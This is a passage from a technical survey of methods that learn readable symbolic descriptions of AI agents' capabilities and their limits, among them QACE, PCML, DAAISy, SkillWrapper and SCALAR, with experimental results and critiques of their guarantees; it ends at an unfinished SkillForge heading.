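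The comparison method, GLIB, explores by setting goals far from the starting state. QACE needed at most 4% as many samples as GLIB's better version to match the accuracy at which that version levelled off. It also finished sooner for three of the four agents that both methods could handle. For this comparison, the researchers measured accuracy more roughly, by drawing one outcome from the learned description and checking whether it matched what happened. Even a perfect description of `pick-item` would fail this check 46% of the time, because two independent draws from the same three outcomes often differ.

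These results provide little evidence about trained policies, because none of the five agents learned its behaviour through reinforcement learning. The café robot used a motion-planning system and the other four used standard planners. The four simulated agents also came from planning competitions, where the true model is a short file of operators, so the assumption that the vocabulary is sufficient held by design.

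### PCML: discovering the capabilities as well

QACE needs an agent with a list of named capabilities, which a trained network usually lacks. PCML (Bramblett and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. It lets the agent act at random in a simulator and detects changes in the predicates. Each change becomes an intent, such as "the agent holds the blue key", and PCML adds similar intents for other objects of the same type. A capability is the agent's attempt to achieve one intent.

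Each capability can have several rules, each with a condition, which may include "or", and a list of outcomes with probabilities. Separate rules can describe an agent that usually gets the key from one part of the room but rarely from another. A QACE operator cannot express this because it has only one list of outcomes.

PCML doesn't compare the possible descriptions one by one. It keeps only two, which mark the limits of what the data allow:

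- The **pessimistic model** contains only transitions that the agent has already shown.
- The **optimistic model** contains every transition that the data haven't ruled out.

In the game with the monster, suppose the agent has only tried to fetch the key while the monster was far away. The pessimistic model has no rule for a monster near the key, so it predicts that nothing will happen in that case. The optimistic model extends the successful rule to it. To find out which is right, the program has to reach a state with the monster near the key and let the agent try. Any result narrows the gap between the two models. Every other description that accounts for all the data lies between them.

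### How tree search designs a test

A useful test may require several steps, because the agent may first have to open a door or move a block to reach the state to be tested. PCML looks for such sequences with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many courses of action and spends more time on the promising ones.

The search starts from one state and keeps two probability distributions, one for where each model predicts the agent will be. At each step it chooses a capability and updates both distributions. Its reward is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if no state is possible under both. To choose the next capability c in state s, the search calculates

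score(c) = Q(s, c) + √2 · √( ln N(s) / N(s, c) )

Q is the estimated value of the capability, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s, c) is the number of times the search has tried the capability there. Suppose the search has visited a state 16 times. One capability has a value of 0.8 after 12 tries, and another has a value of 0.5 after four. Their scores are 1.48 and 1.68, so the search tries the second one again because its value is based on fewer tries.

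After 1,000 such simulations, the program extracts the best policy and the agent carries it out 25 times. The program adds the results to the data and rebuilds both models. It then starts the next test from one of the states the agent has just reached, favoring those the agent has rarely visited. PCML can stop early if 20 tests in a row produce no new information.

Bramblett and colleagues implemented the search in two ways. PCML-E calculates the full distributions. PCML-S uses sampled states and follows only those that both models allow, because if the agent reaches a state that only one model allows, the other is already refuted.

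### What PCML's guarantees cover

In PCML's first theorem, "sound" and "complete" are judged against the recorded data, not the agent's true behaviour. The pessimistic model is sound because it allows only recorded transitions, and complete because it allows all of them. The main text calls the optimistic model sound, but the appendix proves it complete. The appendix must be right, since the optimistic model is meant to allow transitions that nobody has observed.

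A vocabulary with finitely many predicates and objects can describe only finitely many symbolic states. Bramblett and colleagues use this to prove that the two models would match after a finite number of further observations. If the vocabulary is sufficient and the agent has shown every possible outcome in every state, both models also match the true model. With unlimited repetition, their probabilities converge to the true values as well.

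The condition about every outcome is essential. After 25 runs from one state, there is a 7% chance of never having seen a failure that occurs one time in ten, and a 78% chance for one that occurs one time in a hundred. The pessimistic and optimistic models could then agree while both omit the failure. The last of the paper's five theorems leaves out this condition and states that if the two models agree, they are correct. Its proof, however, assumes that the data are already complete.

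### Tests on trained agents and language models

Only one of the agents in these experiments had learned its task through reinforcement learning. It prepares dishes in *Overcooked*, a cooperative kitchen game. The other agents use language models or a planner. The table shows how much lower the variational distance was with PCML than with random sequences of capabilities:

| Agent | What chooses its actions | Environment | Reduction |
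|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | A policy trained by reinforcement learning | Kitchen | 60% (PCML-E) |
| MiniGrid | GPT-4.1-mini | 7-by-7 grid with a key, locked doors and lava | About 60% (PCML-S) |
| SayCan | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, choosing from given skills | Simulated robot with four blocks and a cup | About 20% (PCML-S) |

The program also tested LAO*, a planner for uncertain environments, and Phi-4, a model that received pictures of stacked blocks. In the ordinary version of the blocks world, random exploration needed 19 times as many capability runs as PCML to reach the same accuracy. PCML's advantage was smaller for SayCan and Phi-4, whose highly erratic behavior made systematic testing less useful.

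Bramblett and colleagues calculated these percentages after removing rules under which the agent never achieves its intent, along with capabilities it never managed at all. A user who wants to know when an agent will fail needs those rules to be accurate too.

The descriptions themselves contained several surprises:

- The MiniGrid agent gets the blue key 80% of the time when it starts in the north-west of the grid, but fails when it starts near the key.
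- The same agent reaches the north-west only 10% of the time, and on the way it picks up a key and opens a door that it doesn't need.
- SayCan puts the green block on the yellow one in about 6% of attempts. In 40%, it picks up the whole tower instead. Its object detector often mistakes the yellow block for the green one when they are close together.
- When LAO* has to put block A down on another block, it always chooses C if nothing is on top of it, and otherwise B.

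The last example reflects a habit of the planner, not a limit on what it can do. PCML records what an agent does when it receives an intent, so its descriptions mix ability with preference. Bramblett and colleagues call separating the two an open problem. The descriptions can still be useful, because someone working with the agent needs to know about the unnecessary door, whatever the reason for it.

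All of these examples come from the language models and the planner. The paper's table of notable capabilities has no entry for the Overcooked agent, the only policy trained by reinforcement learning, so readers have an accuracy score for that agent but no description they could judge.

### Repairing a description after the agent has changed

To learn a description, PCML ran for up to three hours on Overcooked and up to two days on most of the other problems. If developers had to relearn the description from scratch after every update to the agent, they might not keep it current. DAAISy, the system Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava present in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (2022), starts from the old description and looks for the parts that no longer fit.

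Nayyar and colleagues give the example of a rover that collects rock samples. It used to need a half-charged battery, but after an update it needs a full one. Mission planners who don't know about the change will send it for samples it cannot collect. The update changes five entries in the description of this one action, two in the precondition and three in the effect.

New abilities are fairly easy to spot. If the old description requires a full battery and a recording shows the rover taking a sample with half a charge, that requirement must be wrong. Lost abilities are harder to spot, because a recording of successful behaviour doesn't contain the actions the agent can no longer perform.

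DAAISy compares plan lengths to find parts of the old description that may no longer hold. It assumes that the agent always uses the shortest plan that reaches its goal. Suppose the old description yields a two-step plan, to drive to the rock and take the sample, but the updated rover drives to the rock, recharges and then takes the sample. The rover would have used the shorter plan if it could, so something in that plan must have stopped working. DAAISy compares the two plans step by step until they differ, then marks every entry for the old plan's action at that step as suspect. In this example, those are the entries for taking a sample.

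It then asks the agent questions about the suspect entries only, using the group's earlier query algorithm. The experiments covered six standard planning problems. DAAISy received one recording of ten steps and an old description in which half of the entries were wrong. To reach the same accuracy, the earlier algorithm started from nothing:

| Problem | Queries with DAAISy | Queries from scratch | Entries in the description |
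|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 6.5 | 15.0 | 20 |
| Miconic | 7.7 | 32.0 | 36 |
| Satellite | 9.0 | 34.0 | 50 |
| Blocksworld | 11.4 | 40.0 | 52 |
| Termes | 27.0 | 115.0 | 134 |
| Rovers | 61.0 | 316.0 | 402 |

The saving reduces accuracy. The earlier algorithm continues until it finds the complete correct description, while DAAISy checks an entry only if the recording gives a reason to. When more than half of the entries had changed, at least 70% were correct after the repair in five of the six problems. When all of them had changed, at least half were correct in every problem. These are large improvements on the old descriptions, but a reader of the repaired file can't tell which entries are still out of date. Nayyar and colleagues leave open how much an agent has to change before starting again is better.

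The experiments also simulated the change by altering entries at random, not by retraining an agent. Retraining may change many skills slightly instead of a few completely. A trained policy is also unlikely to take the shortest route every time, and harmless detours would make unchanged actions appear to have changed. The queries would correct this, but DAAISy would lose part of its advantage.

DAAISy also assumes fixed results, so it cannot yet repair the descriptions that QACE and PCML produce. Small changes in a probability would be hard to detect from a short recording. If a skill's success rate drops from 90% to 80%, it still has a 38% chance of succeeding at least nine times in the next ten runs.

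### What the extra detail costs a reader

The deterministic `fetch-key` operator contains four statements, two in the precondition and two in the effect. The probabilistic version contains eight, plus three numbers. `pick-item` grows much less, from seven statements to eight, because one of the two added outcomes is a single statement and the other is empty. The growth comes from outcomes that repeat most of each other's content, as the two successful outcomes of `fetch-key` do.

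Extra outcomes complicate a plan faster than they complicate a single operator. If every skill has three outcomes, a sequence of five skills can unfold in up to 243 ways. A planning program can add up the probabilities, but a person would probably follow only the most likely course. One compromise is to stop after QACE's first stage, when the operator lists the possible outcomes without their probabilities. That is enough to warn the café robot's owner that picking up a can might drain the battery.

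Several rules for one capability can be easier to use than a single average, though they take up more space. The MiniGrid agent succeeds 80% of the time when it starts in the north-west but fails when it starts near the key. If half of the tests had started in each place, a single rule would give a success rate of 40%, which is wrong for both.

Losing parameters is a more serious problem. QACE produces one operator that covers any item and any location. Bramblett and colleagues tried to generalize their rules similarly, but accuracy was poor because the MiniGrid agent could pick up the key from some quarters of the grid and not from others that were connected in the same way. They therefore kept a separate description for each combination of objects. Agents that behave irregularly need longer descriptions, and they are also the ones users most need described.

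The papers give only partial information about size. Verma, Karia and Srivastava list the vocabulary and the number of capabilities for each of QACE's test agents in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Black-Box Sequential Decision-Making Systems* (2023), an extended version of their paper:

| Agent | Predicates | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Café robot | 5 | 4 |
| Warehouse robot | 8 | 4 |
| Driving agent | 4 | 2 |
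| First-responder robot | 13 | 10 |
| Elevator controller | 12 | 10 |

The full model of the driving agent fits on half a page, although a flat tyre still appears in it as the double negative `(not (not-flattire))`. The elevator controller has capabilities with up to five parameters. Bramblett and colleagues don't report how many rules PCML learned for any agent, and the examples in their table are short English summaries instead of complete rules.

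None of these papers tested its descriptions on readers. The earlier survey about the Zelda game used deterministic capabilities, so it provides no evidence about how people handle probabilities and exceptions. Someone who reads that the agent gets the blue key 80% of the time from the north-west may later remember only that it can get the key.

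## Inventing named predicates for existing skills: SkillWrapper

*From Skills to Symbols* derived its symbols from what the skills do, but their names were numbers. The later systems use readable predicates, but people wrote these in advance and could leave out something the skills depend on. In *SkillWrapper*, Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025) try to derive readable predicates from the skills themselves. Their program runs a robot's existing skills and looks for attempts whose different outcomes can't be explained by the predicates it already has. It then prompts a foundation model, a large general-purpose network that accepts text and images, for a new predicate with an English name and definition. The same model (GPT-5 in the experiments) classifies each predicate as true or false from camera images. George Konidaris, who led the earlier work, is a coauthor.

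### Running skills to find out where they fail

SkillWrapper treats each skill as a black box that the robot can run but not inspect. Every skill has a pre-success set I, the states from which it succeeds, and a success set β, the states that count as success. SkillWrapper starts without either set. After each attempt, it receives an image of the result and a signal indicating success or failure.

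SkillWrapper starts without predicates, operators or tasks. It repeatedly runs a sequence of skills, invents predicates if it needs any, and learns operators from everything it has recorded so far.

Successful attempts alone reveal little about preconditions, so the sequences should include some failures. The foundation model proposes five sequences of at least 15 skills, and the program scores each one for balance and coverage. Balance is high if the current operators predict the desired mix of successes and failures. Coverage is high if the sequence contains pairs of consecutive skills that the robot has rarely tried, since one skill often creates the conditions for the next. The program discards any sequence that another one beats on these scores and picks one of the rest at random.

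### Two attempts that the vocabulary can't tell apart

One of the test robots works at a table with a mug, a teapot, a plate, a bowl and a sponge. According to its learned operators, it can stack things only on a clean, empty plate. Suppose that its vocabulary so far contains only `gripper_empty` and `holding`. A new predicate could then arise as follows:

1. The robot holds the bowl, runs `Stack` on a clean plate and succeeds. The program learns an operator that requires the robot to be holding the bowl.
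2. Later the plate has food on it. The robot holds the bowl and runs `Stack` again, but this time it fails.
3. The two starting states look identical in the vocabulary, so the operator predicts success for both. Some predicate must be missing.
4. The program sends the foundation model the two images from before the attempts, along with their outcomes and the existing predicates. It asks for one new predicate that is visible in the images.
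5. The model proposes `plate_is_dirty`, defined as visible food traces on the plate's upper surface.
6. The program relearns the operators with this predicate and counts how many recorded attempts they sort correctly into successes and failures. It keeps the predicate if the share is above a threshold, which was 50% for the robots and 60% in simulation.

The new operator for `Stack` includes `(not (plate_is_dirty ?plate))`, because the plate was clean in every successful attempt.

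In general, let Φ be the set of states in which the current operators predict that a skill will succeed. The program looks for a new predicate if it has recorded two attempts at the same skill, from states s₁ and s₂, such that

s₁ ∈ Φ and s₁ ∈ I, but s₂ ∈ Φ and s₂ ∉ I

SkillWrapper also looks for a new predicate when a successful and a failed attempt at the same skill change exactly the same predicates. For example, a second robot can spread peanut butter on bread. None of its other skills depends on the result, so a failed precondition would never reveal that a predicate is missing. But without a predicate for the spread peanut butter, a successful attempt looks the same as a failed one, so this robot's vocabulary includes `SpreadOn`. Most predicates, however, came from mistaken predictions about where a skill can succeed.

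This reasoning assumes that skills are deterministic, so different results must come from different starting states. But if a gripper slips at random once in ten attempts, the images taken before a success and a failure might differ only in the lighting, and the model would still have to propose a predicate.

Testing each proposal on all the recorded attempts should filter out some of these accidents, but the test is lenient. Yang and colleagues write that the program checks whether a new predicate improves the model, but their printed algorithm only compares the share of correctly sorted attempts with the threshold. If the old vocabulary already sorts 70% correctly, a predicate that adds nothing can still pass.

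### From recordings to operators

The program replaces objects with parameters and groups successful attempts at a skill by what changed. Each group becomes one operator. The shared change is its effect, and its precondition consists of everything that was the same before all the attempts in the group, as long as it involves one of the skill's objects. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts at `PickUp`:

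| Object | Before | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle | On the table, hand free | Robot holds it, hand no longer free, bottle no longer on the table |
| Apple | On the table, hand free | Robot holds it, hand no longer free, apple no longer on the table |
| Bottle | Not on the table, hand free | Robot holds it, hand no longer free |

The first two attempts produce an operator that requires the object to be on a table. The third produces a separate operator that requires only a free hand and a bottle the robot isn't already holding.

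If the bottle is on the table, both operators apply, but they predict different results. The second predicts that the robot ends up holding a bottle that is still on the table.

### Correct, sound and complete models

Yang and colleagues define three properties of a learned model. Let Ξ be the set of states in which the operators predict that a skill has succeeded.

- **Correct:** for every skill and every state s, s ∈ I if and only if s ∈ Φ, and s ∈ β if and only if s ∈ Ξ.
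- **Sound:** in every plan that the operators allow, each skill succeeds when its turn comes, and the predicates true afterwards are exactly those that the operators predict.
- **Complete:** whenever some sequence of skills reaches a goal, the operators allow a plan that reaches it.

The SkillWrapper paper proves that any correct model the method learns is also sound and complete. However, the paper's definition of soundness excludes plans that pass through a state where two operators for the same skill apply and predict different effects, as in the bottle example.

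This is a large exception. In the paper's model of a simulated kitchen, one operator for `Pick` requires only that the hand is empty and that the item has nothing on top of it and isn't already in the hand. The model has separate operators, with different effects, for picking an item up from a work surface and from a stack, but this operator also applies in both cases. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover any plan that includes either action.

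Another theorem is that once the program has resolved every pair of attempts that calls for a new predicate, its operators agree with all the successes and failures recorded so far. This holds even if the foundation model mislabels the images, because the theorem depends only on how the model's labels relate to the outcomes. A predicate with wrong labels could satisfy it if the errors happened to separate successes from failures. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the foundation model will find a suitable predicate for every pair.

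Predictions about new attempts require a stronger assumption, that all the predicate labels are correct. Let H be the set of models that the program could learn, and let K be the number of rounds of exploration. In the simplest version of the theorem,

P(error > ε) ≤ |H| · e^(−Kε)

The error is the average probability that the operators are wrong about an attempt made during exploration. It approaches zero as K grows, but H is enormous. The tabletop robot had six predicates of up to two parameters, five objects and five skills. With the paper's bound on the size of H, the formula would guarantee nothing for this robot until after more than 10⁷⁴ rounds. The robot had three rounds of 15 attempts, so the evidence that the method works with realistic amounts of data has to come from experiments.

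### Results in simulation and on two robots

The simulated kitchen, called Robotouille, has six objects and skills for picking up, placing, stacking, cutting and cooking. Yang and colleagues wrote 20 easy problems with solutions of up to seven steps, 20 hard ones with up to 15, and ten impossible ones, for which the right answer is that no plan exists. The results are averages over several runs:

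| Method | Easy, solved | Hard, solved | Impossible, recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators written by a planning expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper without the two scores for sequences | 76% | 24% | 80% |
| The simulator's own predicates, with learned operators | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| ViLa: a foundation model chooses each action, without operators | 46% | 14% | 20% |
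| A foundation model invents predicates from all images at once | 23% | 2% | 63% |
| SkillWrapper with random exploration | 4% | 0% | 100% |

The last column can't be interpreted on its own. Random exploration gets a perfect score there because its model could barely plan anything, so it also found no plans for impossible problems.

Another method planned with the simulator's own eight predicates and received their true values. These predicates describe every state unambiguously, but none of them expresses that an item has nothing on top of it, which `Pick` requires. The planner therefore kept trying to pull items out from the bottom of a stack. SkillWrapper invented `top_surface_clear` for the missing condition, so its predicates suited the skills better than the ones that experts had designed for the same simulator.

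The tabletop robot learned in three small environments, each with some of the five objects, and then had to plan with all five. In the small environments, SkillWrapper solved about 77% of the problems, compared with 67% for the expert's operators. Each percentage is based on only 15 attempts, so the difference is one or two problems. With all five objects, SkillWrapper needed an average of 4.0 plans before one worked, compared with 5.3 for the expert's operators.

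Yang and colleagues suggest that a foundation model may be better at judging predicates it wrote itself. The expert's wording probably contributed too. For example, the expert defined `is_clean` as "cleaned after wiping", which is hard to judge from a single image because it refers to the plate's past. The invented definition describes the food traces to look for.

In the peanut-butter task, the robot has two arms and six skills. It can get stuck because it can't put down the jar, clean the bread or pick up the knife after dropping it. SkillWrapper improved with each round, and within five rounds it overtook all the methods that had no expert knowledge. All the experiments used about 9,300 calls to GPT-5, which cost $96.59 in total.

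None of the robots' skills came from reinforcement learning. They used motion planning and recorded movements.

### Misjudged predicates

The researchers checked GPT-5's judgments of the predicates against the images by hand. It was right 98.5% of the time for the two-armed robot but only 86.7% for the tabletop robot. It judged four of the tabletop robot's six predicates correctly every time, but was right only 60% of the time on `gripper_empty` and `holding`. The researchers traced these mistakes to the sponge, whose colour was probably too close to the background. These two predicates caused all of the tabletop robot's planning failures.

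An average can therefore hide the errors that matter most. A plan depends on every predicate in it, and nearly all of this robot's skills depend on what it is holding. The operators for holding and releasing objects looked sensible, so a reader could not have guessed that they failed for one particular object.

Accuracy also varied with the camera position and the objects. GPT-5 judged all the tabletop predicates correctly from one camera position, but its accuracy on `holding` fell to 80% from a position farther away. Accuracy on `stacked_on` fell to 73% when the researchers replaced objects with new ones, perhaps because the predicate's definition refers to a plate and the model took a small plate for a saucer. An operator's accuracy can therefore change even when the robot, its skills and the text stay the same.

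### Readable names that give the wrong reason

A predicate can also mislead even when the foundation model evaluates it correctly. The two-armed robot can take the knife out of a container but can't pick it up from the table. The learned operator accounts for this with `InContainer`, while the expert's version requires `is_upright`.

If the knife was always either standing in the container or lying on the table, both predicates fit the recordings equally well. They differ for a knife lying flat in a wide bowl. If the expert is right, the robot can't pick that knife up, but someone reading `InContainer` would expect that it could. `InContainer` scored 98.3% in the test of the judge's accuracy, but that test can't reveal this problem.

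Other preconditions come from the experiment's setup and aren't needed for the skill. The learned operator for spreading requires the robot to hold the jar in its left hand, because the robot had no way to put the jar down. A reader could wrongly conclude that spreading requires the jar, which is not in the expert's operator. In capability discovery, the program could have tested this by placing the robot in a state without the jar, but a real robot has to reach that state by itself.

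Yang and colleagues guard against one kind of misleading name by instructing the foundation model not to propose predicates about whether an object is reachable or graspable, since images don't show this clearly. Without that instruction, the model might propose `reachable` after the robot fails to grasp a distant cup, then judge new images by how close the cup looks to the gripper. It could then count a nearby cup behind a teapot as reachable even though the arm can't get to it.

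A meaningless symbol such as `symbol12` is safer in one respect, because readers have to look at the states it covers and could notice the blocked cups among them. If they see `(reachable ?cup)` instead, they already know the word and have no reason to check the images. But a name with a precise definition is easier to test, because anyone can compare the classifier's answer for an image with the definition and count the mistakes. This test isn't possible for `symbol12`, which has no intended meaning.

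Vague definitions lose this advantage. *TANDEM* (2026), a later system in which a vision-language model also invents and judges predicates, uses the example `IsOpen(x)`, defined as "x is open". This definition leaves unclear whether a box with its lid ajar counts as open.

SkillWrapper's descriptions can also be long, even when the words are familiar. It doesn't filter out synonyms or opposites, so the two-armed robot's predicates include both `LidOff` and `Closed`, and both `HeldByRobot` and `InLeftGripper`. The learned operator for scooping peanut butter has 11 preconditions, while the expert's has five. Yang and colleagues call the result human-interpretable but didn't test it on readers.

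### Concepts that the user supplies

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for explaining why a proposed plan fails in terms the user chooses. The user names concepts such as "skull on the left", and a classifier learns each one from positive and negative examples. The user doesn't need to know how the agent represents its states, as they would to write an abstraction function by hand.

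In their version of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent jumps over a skull to reach a key. A user might ask why it doesn't just walk left. The program simulates the user's plan, finds the first action that fails, and looks for a missing precondition:

1. It lists every concept that is absent from the state where the action failed, including negated concepts such as "no skull on the left".
2. It samples nearby states in which the same action works.
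3. It crosses out any concept that is absent from one of these states, since the action evidently doesn't need it.
4. It presents one of the remaining concepts as the explanation. Here, moving left failed because there was a skull on the left.

If no concept remains, the program reports that the vocabulary is incomplete. SkillWrapper would prompt a foundation model for a new predicate at this point.

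A concept can also remain a possible precondition just because it is true in almost every state. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence for each explanation. Suppose a concept holds in a fraction p of all states and the classifiers make no errors. Each observed state where the action works and the concept holds then multiplies the odds that the concept is a precondition by 1/p. Ten such states multiply the odds by about 1,000 if p = 0.5, but even 100 multiply them by less than three if p = 0.99.

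The confidence score matters because users choose the concepts, and Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations in a user's own terms can easily confirm what the user already believes. The score is meant to prevent the program from giving a familiar but poorly supported reason. SkillWrapper's operators don't have such a score.

The program found the correct missing precondition for all four failed plans in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its lowest confidence was about 51%, for a very common concept. However, the researchers themselves marked actions that changed nothing or led to certain death as impossible, so these "preconditions" include conditions for staying alive.

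They also tested the explanations on graduate students. In 19 of 20 comparisons, participants preferred an explanation with the missing precondition to a shorter one that only identified the failed action. In a second test, participants played a version of the puzzle game Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. After a mistake, one group saw the missing precondition and the other saw a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of the screen most relevant to an agent's choice:

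| Explanation | Participants | Average time | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant. But the precondition almost gave away the solution, since a player who learns that the switch must be on only has to find it. The experiment is good evidence that a single relevant precondition helps people more than a highlighted image. It doesn't show whether people could use a full operator with 11 conditions.

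### Learning predicates and skills from the same demonstrations

The program in *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (Keller, Tanneberg and Peters, 2025) starts with recordings of a simulated robot arm completing whole tasks, together with the position, colour and other features of every object. It doesn't need the finished skills that SkillWrapper requires or the finished vocabulary that *Bridging the Gap* requires.

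It looks for relations between objects that stay constant from one moment to the next, such as the position of a cup relative to a tray. It groups similar values into clusters, and each cluster becomes a candidate predicate. To choose a set of predicates P from these candidates, it maximizes

Σ (number of symbolic states in each demonstration) − α · (number of operators)

The first term favours predicates that divide the demonstrations into many short pieces, which are easier to learn as skills. The second penalizes vocabularies that need many operators, because each operator gets its own skill and more skills would leave fewer examples for each. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. The program also requires that no plan in the learned model be shorter than the one in the demonstration. For example, if the model allowed a robot to put a block into a box without opening the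 lid, it would probably be missing a predicate.

The program then learns operators much as SkillWrapper does and trains a neural network for each operator to imitate the matching parts of the demonstrations. Keller and colleagues tested this on painting blocks, pouring tea and building a bridge. With 300 demonstrations, the success rate was high in all three environments, even with more objects than in training. When they replaced the symbolic planner with a neural network that chose the next skill, the system failed to generalize to new goals or additional objects.

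These predicates have no names at first, so the researchers overlaid images of the states in which each one was true and chose names such as `cup-on-tray`. They could then name the operators too, such as `PAINT_BLOCK`. They base their claim that the results are interpretable on their own success at naming them.

The program calculates each predicate from exact positions, so it avoids the visual mistakes that SkillWrapper made with the sponge. But a predicate's name can still suggest a broader meaning than the program checks. For example, `cup-on-tray` is true only if the cup's position relative to the tray is close to one from the demonstrations. If the cup was near the middle of a large tray in every demonstration, a cup in the corner might not count as being on the tray.

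*Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (2026) connects the two kinds of learning more closely by making each skill a network that generates a sequence of movements and predicts which predicates will be true along the way. A planner can use these predictions to order the skills and monitor their progress. But since the same network produces both the movements and the predictions, someone still has to check the predictions against what the robot does.

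## Language models that write the description: SCALAR and SkillForge

In SkillWrapper, a foundation model supplied only the predicates. In SCALAR and SkillForge, both from 2026, a language model writes the whole description. SCALAR's model writes it before training, and reinforcement learning then has to produce a skill that matches it. SkillForge's model writes it afterwards by summarizing what an agent did.

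### SCALAR: from an operator to a trained skill

*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to play Craftax, a survival game in which it gathers materials, builds tools and must eat, drink and sleep to stay alive. One of the hardest goals in the smaller version, Craftax-Classic, is to mine a diamond. This takes a chain of more than ten steps, because the agent needs each tool to get the material for the next.

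The game stores the agent's inventory and achievements as named variables, which serve as the vocabulary. The language model, GPT-5, reads the game's tutorial and lists useful skills with their effects. It then works out what each skill requires and what it uses up. In PDDL with numerical variables, the operator for an iron pickaxe looks like this:

```
(:action make-iron-pickaxe
  :precondition (and (placed table) (placed furnace)
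                     (has stone-pickaxe)
                     (>= (wood) 2) (>= (iron) 1) (>= (coal) 1))
  :effect (and (has iron-pickaxe)
               (decrease (wood) 1)
               (decrease (iron) 1)
               (decrease (coal) 1)))
```

A program discards any skill whose precondition the other skills can't bring about, and any skill whose effect another skill already achieves. For the diamond task, it kept eight of the twelve skills GPT-5 described.

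GPT-5 then translates each effect into two short functions, one that decides whether the skill has succeeded and one that calculates the reward. In the published example, for a stone pickaxe, the first function checks whether the agent has a pickaxe of stone or better. The second is

reward = (new pickaxe level − old level) + 0.01 × (old distance to the table − new distance)

The first term rewards the effect itself. The second gives the agent a small reward for approaching the table, so it has something to learn from before it makes its first pickaxe.

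The agent can practise a skill only where the precondition holds, so a STRIPS-style planner looks for a sequence of trained skills that makes it hold. Before it can practise making a stone pickaxe, for instance, the agent collects seven wood, places a table, makes a wooden pickaxe and collects three stone. It then trains in 1,024 copies of the game at once. A skill counts as learned when it succeeds 30% of the time (80% according to one appendix), and the operator doesn't include this threshold.

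Earlier skills keep training along with the new one and get credit for what happens later. So while collecting iron, the agent learns not to run towards the ore if its health is low and an enemy is nearby, since it would not live to make the pickaxe. This caution makes the skill more useful, but the operator doesn't describe it because the vocabulary for skills leaves out health and enemies.

### Correcting the operator from rollouts

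GPT-5's first estimate was that an iron pickaxe takes three iron, as it does in *Minecraft*, but in Craftax it takes one. Once the agent starts to succeed, SCALAR gives GPT-5 the operator and recordings of ten of the first successful attempts, and asks it to correct anything the recordings disprove. If the agent starts with three iron and still has two after making the pickaxe, the estimate was too high. When the operator changes, SCALAR discards the partly trained policy and restarts training.

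On the way to the diamond, three such corrections reduced the amounts that the agent collected by more than half:

| Material | GPT-5's estimate | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 19 | 9 |
| Stone | 11 | 5 |
| Iron | 3 | 1 |

An estimate that is too low is harder to detect. Zabounidis and colleagues imagine a pickaxe that needs three pieces of iron when the planner supplies only two. Most attempts fail, but occasionally the agent finds another piece nearby and succeeds. Comparing only the first and last states of a successful attempt would suggest that two are enough. SCALAR therefore records every state in between, which shows the agent picking up the third piece.

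If a skill succeeds in fewer than 2% of attempts, GPT-5 receives failed attempts instead and can add missing preconditions. The added preconditions must be effects of skills that the agent could learn, so that the planner can still find a way to satisfy them.

The instructions to GPT-5 make some errors hard to remove. GPT-5 is asked to list recommended requirements as well as necessary ones, and to estimate consumption slightly high. When it later reviews the operator, it is told never to remove a tool from the precondition unless a recording shows that the skill works without it. But the planner supplies the tool before every attempt, so the recordings will hardly ever show this. SCALAR could test whether the tool is needed by saving and restoring the game, as capability discovery does, but it doesn't. A tool in one of its preconditions may therefore be essential or merely recommended by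 GPT-5.

### What the corrections contributed

Zabounidis and colleagues compared SCALAR with six reinforcement-learning agents that had no separate skills. Each method trained for a billion steps, and the results are averages over five runs. SCALAR normally saves the game when a skill's precondition first holds and starts most later attempts from there. The last two columns of the table show what happened when the researchers removed this feature, and then the corrections as well:

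| Goal | Best agent without skills | SCALAR | No saved games | No saved games or corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat a plant | 55.3% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 0.0% |
| Collect a diamond | 46.9% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 67.3% |
| Enter the dungeon | 96.5% | 58.4% | 58.9% | 22.9% |
| Unlock the ladder to the Gnomish Mines | 1.9% | 35.0% | 11.5% | 0.4% |
| Enter the Gnomish Mines | 0.0% | 9.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

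The first two goals are from Craftax-Classic and the others are from the full game. The difference between the last two columns is the effect of the corrections alone. They added about 21 percentage points for the diamond. The paper also credits the corrections with the increase from 0% to 9% in the Gnomish Mines, but most of that came from the saved games.

SCALAR's lead over the other agents comes from its narrower training as well as its descriptions. It trained only the skills its plan required, while the other agents earned rewards for every achievement in the game, including making swords, which are no use for mining. This focus was a disadvantage in the dungeon, where the agent arrived with little experience of combat because no operator had required it to fight the zombies on the surface.

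Eating a plant shows how much an operator can leave out. The plant takes about 600 steps to ripen, which the tutorial doesn't mention, and the agent has to stay alive in the meantime. Zabounidis and colleagues write that the analysis of successful attempts identified what the agent needed to survive, but they don't print the corrected operator. The instructions for failed attempts forbid adding eating, drinking or sleeping as preconditions, because the planner would schedule each of them only once. The agent must have learned to repeat them within the skill. When the researchers used a transformer, a network with a memory of earlier steps, the same training procedure produced a skill that never succeeded, and they couldn't explain why.

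The researchers also changed the game's recipes to see whether SCALAR would notice. Success at collecting a diamond was as follows:

| Change | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| The iron pickaxe costs two iron instead of one | 5.4% | 86.1% |
| The iron pickaxe costs two wood | 61.0% | 81.8% |
| The table costs three wood instead of two | 0.7% | 86.7% |
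| The iron sword, which the agent doesn't need, costs three iron | 88.1% | 87.0% |

This is the best evidence in the paper that the corrections work, because the researchers knew exactly what was wrong with each operator. It also shows that underestimates can do much more harm than overestimates. GPT-5's original overestimates reduced coverage and made the agent waste time, but it still got a diamond in two thirds of games. Underestimates reduced soundness, and being short by a single piece of iron or wood could ruin almost every attempt.

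### SkillForge: skills as written advice

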